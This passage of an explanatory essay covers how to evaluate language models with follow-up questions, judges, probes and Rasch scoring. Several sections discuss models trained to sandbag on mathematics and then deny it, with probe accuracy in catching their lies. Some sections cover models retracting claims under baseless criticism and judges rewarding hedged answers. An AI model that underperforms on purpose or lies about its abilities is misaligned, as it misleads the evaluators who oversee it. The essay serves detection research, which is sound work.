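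False confessions seem less common in newer models. On 160 questions about four other hidden behaviors, Llama 3.3 70B confessed falsely 31 times, compared with once for Qwen 3.5 27B and four times for Qwen 3.6 27B. Still, an examiner should ask an honest version of the model, or at least similar models, the same questions before relying on a "yes".

A "no" can also be false without being a lie. Cooney and colleagues argue that many models trained to underperform may have learned a habit without believing that they are holding back. If so, a lie detector shouldn't be expected to catch their denials. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by training models that reason explicitly about what they are hiding. The models trained to sandbag on mathematics mentioned sandbagging in their reasoning on 94% of new mathematics questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

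With such models, a judge that read the private reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere, because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. A detector that read the model's internal activity while the model answered "did you lie in the last message?" scored only 0.65.

### Reading the model's internal activity

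A follow-up question may be more useful if the examiner can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, including one from Cooney and colleagues that deliberately underperforms at mathematics.

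The researchers asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. Some denials were lies, because the model did have the goal, and the rest were honest. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No".

The sandbagger was the hardest case. The probe ranked one of the sandbagger's lies above an honest denial only 63% of the time. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 13 of 282 lies.

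The probe did better when the researchers first gave the sandbagger a mathematics question and left its poor answer in view before asking about the hidden goal. It then ranked a lie above an honest denial 93% of the time. It also improved on the other seven models, though its scores on most of them were already higher.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the sandbagger may not have believed it had a hidden goal until it saw an example. This would fit the doubts about what such models believe, and it would be a good reason to question a model about a particular answer rather than its general habits.

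Another possible explanation is that the probe was reacting partly to the model's bad answer, not just to the denial that followed. The lies all came after a mathematics answer in which the model had underperformed, while the honest denials came after answers on other subjects, where it had not. To separate the two effects, the researchers could ask about different goals after the same bad answer, so that some denials would be lies and others would be honest.

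The method also requires access to the model's activations. Developers have this for their own models, but an outside examiner usually doesn't.

### Own-output questions remain untested

None of these studies directly tests whether questions built from a model's own output can expose sandbagging. Pacchiardi and colleagues and Sam and colleagues each asked the same questions after every answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest, because their follow-up question worked much better when the model's own answer was in view. But that question, "Did you respond truthfully?", suits any answer, so an examiner could write it beforehand.

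A direct test would need three candidates: a strong model answering honestly, the same model sandbagging, and an honest weaker model that scores about the same as the sandbagger. Without the weaker model, the experiment might only show that follow-ups distinguish good answers from bad ones. An examiner who didn't know which candidate was which would question each one about its wrong answers.

For the program that returns `seen`, the examiner might ask what it returns for "Ana", "ANA" and "Bo". A weak model that misunderstood the program might predict the names as typed. A sandbagger might forget to pretend and correctly predict "ana" and "bo", which would suggest that it knew about the fault. An honest model can also notice its mistake when asked, so the difference may be small. If sandbaggers gave such revealing replies to 50% of questions and honest weaker models did so for 30%, the examiner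 would need about 34 independent questions to get 19 to 1 evidence of sandbagging.

Questions about good work the model did in ordinary use look more promising. Suppose a model has written a working program for a customer and later appears unable to follow a simple loop in a test. The examiner can show it the old program and ask what one of the loops does. If the model answers correctly, it has shown the ability it seemed to lack. If it fails, it has done worse than a model that can write such a program should.

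Questions that any good reader can pass do little to detect memorization, but they are useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, because an honest model that reads well should pass them whether it worked out the program, memorized it or is seeing it for the first time. If such models pass 97% of these questions, and the questions are independent, one of them would fail three or more out of five only about once in 4,000 examinations.

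The method could still miss a model that reads programs normally and hides only its ability to write them. Such a model would correctly answer every question about the program it wrote earlier, so the examiner's best evidence would be the program itself.

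## Can the scores be trusted and compared?

When an examiner builds questions from each model's own answers, every model takes a different exam, so the scores can't be compared directly as they can on a fixed test set. Two models may both score 80% because they are equally good, or because the better one got harder questions. Kim and colleagues use follow-up questions to learn how a model behaves, and say that directly comparing accuracy across models is not the purpose.

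### How a weaker model can score higher

Kim and colleagues' results show how comparing models' scores directly can mislead. On competition mathematics, GPT-3.5 passed 56% of its follow-ups after a wrong first answer and GPT-4o passed only 17%, although GPT-4o is much better at mathematics. This is probably because GPT-4o failed only the hardest problems. The published pass rates imply that about 7% of GPT-4o's follow-ups came after a wrong answer, compared with about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. They report pass rates after right and wrong answers separately to be fair to models of different ability, but this doesn't make the questions equally hard.

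The way a model writes its first answer can have a similar effect. Suppose an examiner asks either hard questions about particular choices in an answer or easier ones about the subject. A strong model passes 65% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones. A weaker model passes 55% and 85%, so it is ten points worse on both. The strong model writes detailed answers, so eight in ten of the questions it gets are hard. The weaker model writes answers with little detail, so only two in ten are hard. The strong model then scores 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95 = 71%, and the weaker one scores higher, at 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 85 = 79%.

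The real effect may be smaller. In the interviews by Kim and colleagues, 54 of 80 follow-ups to GPT-4o depended on its previous reply, compared with 44 of 80 for the weaker Qwen2.5-Math. If the dependent questions were the hard ones in the example, this difference would give Qwen an advantage of just under four points. That could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores but wouldn't cancel out a large gap. Nobody measured whether the dependent questions were harder, and a difference as large as the one between 54 and 44 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

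The simplest remedy is to ask every model every question, along with the first answer that question was built from. In the invented example, this would give the following results.

| | Questions from the strong model's answers | Questions from the weaker model's answers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 71% | 89% | 80% |
| Weaker model | 61% | 79% | 70% |

The ten-point gap is visible again. The same table shows whether it matters that a question is about the candidate's own work. Let *p*(A, B) be model A's pass rate on questions built from model B's answers. The advantage of having written the answer is

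½ × [(*p*(A, A) − *p*(B, A)) + (*p*(B, B) − *p*(A, B))].

The advantage from having written the answer is ½ × [(71 − 61) + (79 − 89)] = 0, so neither model gains here. Each inner bracket compares the writer of an answer with another model facing the same questions, and adding the two brackets cancels the difference in ability. In the *ReMind* study, by contrast, every model predicted the output of its own programs better than that of other models' programs. If the advantage is close to zero, the examiner could use the same set of texts for every model without losing anything.

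This remedy works only when the model can see the first answer it is asked to discuss. An easier alternative is to add a few identical follow-ups to every exam. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of interviews with people, used four such questions alongside three to five follow-ups that quoted the participant's own words. The fixed questions helped separate the effect of adapting the questions from the effect of asking more of them, though the comparison wasn't quite even because the fixed questions and their answers were shorter. In an exam for models, if a model did well on its tailored questions but badly on the common ones, its tailored questions were probably easy.

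### Putting different exams on one scale

An examiner can also estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores for it. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 19 models that wrote mathematics problems for one another. The design is based on a 1535 contest in which Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other 30 problems. Each model first writes instructions for composing a hard problem in a given field, follows them, and then makes the problem harder. The answer has to be a single mathematical expression so that a program can check it. Every model tries every problem except those it wrote.

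The ratings come from the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. If *s* is a solver's ability and *d* is a problem's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *d*))).

A solver has an even chance when *s* = *d*. Xu and colleagues fit the abilities and difficulties to all 10,062 attempts at once, which corrects for the models having faced slightly different problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote the hardest set and didn't have to solve it. They then convert abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point difference multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.4's solver rating is 2268 and Claude Opus 4.6's is 2043, so GPT-5.4 should solve a little under 80% of the problems on which Opus has an even chance.

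A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. Writing and solving problems turned out to be partly separate skills. The correlation between the published author and solver ratings is about 0.6, and some models were much better at one skill than the other.

| Model | Rank as solver | Rank as author |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2 | 1 |
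| Grok 4.20, high effort | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 19 | 8 |

So the model that answers best isn't necessarily the best choice of examiner.

The ranks make the ratings look more precise than they are. Every solver was right on the same 39% of the problems, so those problems can't help to rank them. Allowing for chance, a model's place could vary across about five ranks on average. The answer keys could also contain mistakes that every model shares, because GPT-5.4 checks a problem only if at least one solver disagrees with the author's answer. Its decisions on the problems it did check were fairly robust. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with its choice to keep or drop a problem in 97.5% of 414 cases.

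These problems are fresh questions that don't depend on anything the solver has written. Applying the same method to own-output questions also requires other models to answer them, because the Rasch model depends only on the difference between ability *s* and difficulty *d*. If only the candidate answers a question, a pass could mean that the candidate is able or that the question is easy, and no calculation can separate the two.

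Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use a permanent panel of nine open models to put scores on a common scale. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for questions that a given model passes about half the time. They apply it to refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, writing under strict constraints, and resisting a user who insists on a false claim. Each panel model tries each question 40 times, and the results set the question's difficulty. A new model then takes an adaptive test drawn from these questions. If it is better or worse than the whole panel, a search program combines requests with complications, such as a role-play or a length limit, until it has about 50 questions near the new model's level. The panel answers these too, which places them on the same scale as the existing questions.

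The scale barely depends on any one panel model. When Wang and colleagues removed each model in turn and recalculated, the missing model's ability estimate moved by at most 0.08, enough to change a 50% chance to 52%. The short adaptive test was less exact. For five models from outside the panel, its estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the category, when the model fell within the panel's range. Outside that range, the average gap reached 0.74. On refusing harmful requests, Falcon-H1R-7B scored 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the full bank, one of the two largest gaps. Adding new questions lowered the estimate to between 3.1 and 3.3.

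An examiner could measure the difficulty of own-output questions by showing the panel the candidate's first answer and recording the panel's pass rates. The panel has to include models close to the candidate's level. The nine models that Wang and colleagues used have 4 to 72 billion parameters and are well behind the leading models of 2026. If a candidate were 4 units above the best panel model, that model would pass less than 2% of the time on questions the candidate had an even chance of passing, and 40 attempts would produce no passes in nearly half of cases. The examiner would know that such questions were hard but couldn't estimate their difficulty well.

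Questions that are ideal for ranking models are poor for detecting memorization. Rankings are most precise when a model passes half its questions. But if models that haven't memorized answers fail half the time, a failure is little evidence of memorization. Detecting memorization requires questions that these models nearly always pass. An examiner should therefore decide whether the exam is for ranking or for detecting memorization before choosing the questions.

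### How often the examiner and the judge are wrong

To check KIEval's scores, Yu and colleagues took 100 conversations, cut each to a single round, and had three people rate the replies from 1 to 4. KIEval's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average human rating, compared with 0.52 for the judge from MT-Bench. The three raters had co-written the paper, though they hadn't seen the replies before. They agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since they rated single rounds, the comparison doesn't test whether KIEval scores a whole five-round conversation as a person would.

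A judge can also be far too generous even when the correlation is high. Yu and colleagues had a second judge, Claude 3 Opus, score models that GPT-4 had already scored on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge.

| Candidate | Score from GPT-4 | Score from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 74.4 | 91.0 |

GPT-4 and Claude, as judges, ranked the candidate models in the same order. But with a pass mark of 90, both LLaMA models would fail on GPT-4's scores and pass on Claude's. Scores from different judges can therefore be compared only after both judges have scored some of the same replies.

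The examiner also makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked three of the interviewer's tasks by hand for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and GPT-4o's accuracy of about 90% is for all three tasks combined.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the seed question | 90% | 84% | 73% |
| Giving feedback on an answer | 86% | 74% | 58% |
| Writing a follow-up question | 94% | 85% | 62% |

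GPT-4o sometimes criticized a correct step, treated the reference solution as the only valid method, or wrote follow-ups about points the candidate hadn't raised. At 94% accuracy, 27% of exams with five follow-ups would contain at least one bad question if the errors were independent. The errors probably cluster, because independent errors in feedback should have lowered accuracy by about 18 points by the third round, but it fell by only 4. If so, fewer than 27% of exams will contain a bad question, but those that do may contain several.

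Marking errors also weaken the evidence from a perfect score. The earlier calculation assumed that honest candidates passed 90% of questions and memorizers passed 50%, so five passes out of five favored understanding by 19 to 1. If the judge marks one reply in ten wrongly, in either direction, the ratio falls to 12 to 1, and if it marks one in four wrongly, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

Scores also vary from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues repeated their interviews of GPT-3.5 and two Llama models five times, giving feedback after each wrong attempt. On hard mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.05 at the first attempt to 0.13 at the fifth. If two equally good models were interviewed once each, the difference between their fifth-attempt scores would have a standard deviation of 0.19, so a gap that large could easily arise by chance. Averaging five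 interviews with each model would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.08.

On factual questions, the spread shrank from 0.024 to 0.008 as the interview went on. This is limited reassurance, because the models' scores were approaching 100%, which left little room for variation. Yu and colleagues switched off random variation, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much another equally fair run might have differed.

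These problems get worse when the candidate is stronger than the examiner. A weak judge may reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, and a weak examiner may not see which part of an answer is doubtful. Screening doesn't solve this. KIEval keeps only seed questions that GPT-4 can answer, so a candidate that knows more than GPT-4 has little chance to show it.

Researchers can check an examiner's competence more easily when they control what the candidates know. Challen and Zilles tested their chat-based exam on models assigned to play students with different levels of knowledge about a topic. They invented the topic so that a model playing an ignorant student could not use facts from its training. If a student without the necessary information scores well in such a trial, either the examiner leaked it or the judge gave undeserved credit.

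Questions that a program can mark are better where possible, because the program doesn't need to be more capable than the candidate. It can run code, check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, or check whether a text obeys a word limit. It can't mark an explanation of why the candidate made a choice, but an examiner can often ask about the consequences of the choice instead. For example, instead of asking why the invented program keeps both `seen` and `result`, the examiner could ask for a list on which checking `result` alone would change the output, then run both versions on that list to check the reply.

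### Giving way under criticism

Examiners often challenge an answer to see whether the model can defend it. A model that drops a correct answer after a baseless objection may look as if it never understood the answer. Models differ greatly in how readily they back down when challenged.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Each model criticized a paragraph and then revised it to address its own criticisms, without adding new results. The table compares the share of the paragraphs' original claims that the model retracted in these revisions with the share it retracted when it only polished the writing.

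| Model | After one round of criticism | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

In one case, the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", but according to the revision they did not claim this. The models had received no new evidence before the revision.

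Suppose an honest candidate answers 90% of follow-ups correctly, and the examiner then challenges every answer and counts any withdrawn answer as a fail. If the candidate withdraws correct answers at the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol retracted claims, its pass rate falls to about 74%. An examiner who flags anyone with three or fewer passes out of five would wrongly flag 40% of such candidates. At Claude Opus 5.5's rate, she would wrongly flag 10%, though both groups of candidates could know exactly the same things.

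This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because many of the retractions were justified. In a related task, GPT-6 Astra had to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and two PhD students compared a sample of its rewrites with the full papers. Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions. They agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary, and none involved a claim that both thought the paper supported. The claims also came from human authors, and a model may defend its own answers more firmly or less firmly than theirs.

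A fairer exam would challenge right and wrong answers equally often, in the same neutral words. The score would be the share of right answers the candidate keeps minus the share of wrong answers it keeps. This would measure how well the candidate tells them apart, so one that always or never backs down would get zero. KIEval's instructions to its examiner described the candidate's answer as probably incorrect, whether it was right or wrong.

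Judges may add to the problem by rewarding caution. When Liao and colleagues had two models review the rewritten paragraphs, the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored higher than the polished ones. Removing only the unsupported qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.8 points out of 10, though part of the drop may have come from shortening the text. Yet both students considered 36 of the 60 such qualifications they checked redundant, and four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read. If judges do prefer hedged answers, a model that answers vaguely gets higher scores as well as easier questions.

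### Training for the exam

Developers could train a model on recorded interviews, as described earlier, or on questions it writes itself. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) show in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that a model can improve this way. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, a single instruction naming a topic. The model wrote a problem and answered it several times, and training rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. Training also rewarded the model for writing problems on which its answers were neither all the same nor all different. For programming, a coding version of the model wrote five tests for each problem, and the reward was the share of tests that its solution passed.

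| Test | Before training | Trained on its own questions | Rewarded only for correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79% | 95% | 83% |
| Linear equations | 44% | 60% | 55% |
| Programming problems | 32% | 39% | not tested |

The last column is a control in which the model was rewarded for laying out its answer correctly, whether or not the answer was right. This reward produced only a small part of the improvement on multiplication but 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, so most of the gain on equations may have come from learning how to present an answer. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as real gains in reasoning, which is convincing for multiplication but less so for equations, where the remaining gap is about five questions on a test of 100.

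The model was answering new questions and didn't have to defend earlier work. A developer could easily adapt the method, though, by having a model write an answer and question itself about it, then rewarding the best replies. Whether this would teach understanding depends on what earns the reward. If a program runs the code and rewards correct predictions, the model has to get better at predicting what code does, which is a real skill but falls short of being able to write the program. If another model grades the replies, the model being trained can also earn more reward just by learning what the grader scores highly.

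Rewarding the most common answer is risky in a different way, because it can reinforce a mistake. In one printed example, the model had to work out 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. It rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235, but the correct result is about 235.7. If the model had made the same mistake in most of its attempts, training would have rewarded the wrong answer. A model trained this way on questions about its own work could end up supporting a false claim very consistently.

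The format control would work for examinations too. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on correct defences of its answers, and train another by rewarding any reply that cited a line and gave a reason, whether or not the reason was true. If both copies then did equally well in the exam, the exam would mostly be measuring presentation.

### Cost and reproducibility

An interview costs more than marking a single answer but far less than using a human evaluator. At GPT-4 Turbo prices, Kim and colleagues put their own method at $0.07 per evaluation and KIEval at $0.14. Marking one answer cost $0.01, and a human evaluator cost $2.44.

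The remedies for unequal difficulty require even more replies. If ten models each get 1,000 questions of their own, the examiner needs 10,000 replies. Putting every question to every model takes 100,000. She can avoid most of the extra replies by giving each question to only two or three other models, since a Rasch rating combines the results of many questions. A panel also needs many replies. If nine models attempt each question 40 times, adding 50 questions takes 18,000 replies.

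An exam built from a model's own answers is harder to repeat than a fixed test. The company that owns the examiner model may withdraw it, and a candidate that changes a few words of its first answer may get different later questions. A new judge can mark saved transcripts again, but the transcripts don't provide an exam for next year's model, which will write different first answers. To compare that model with this year's, testers can show it the old answers and questions, provided that it hasn't trained on them. Testers therefore have to keep some transcripts private, and outsiders can't check the marks on those.
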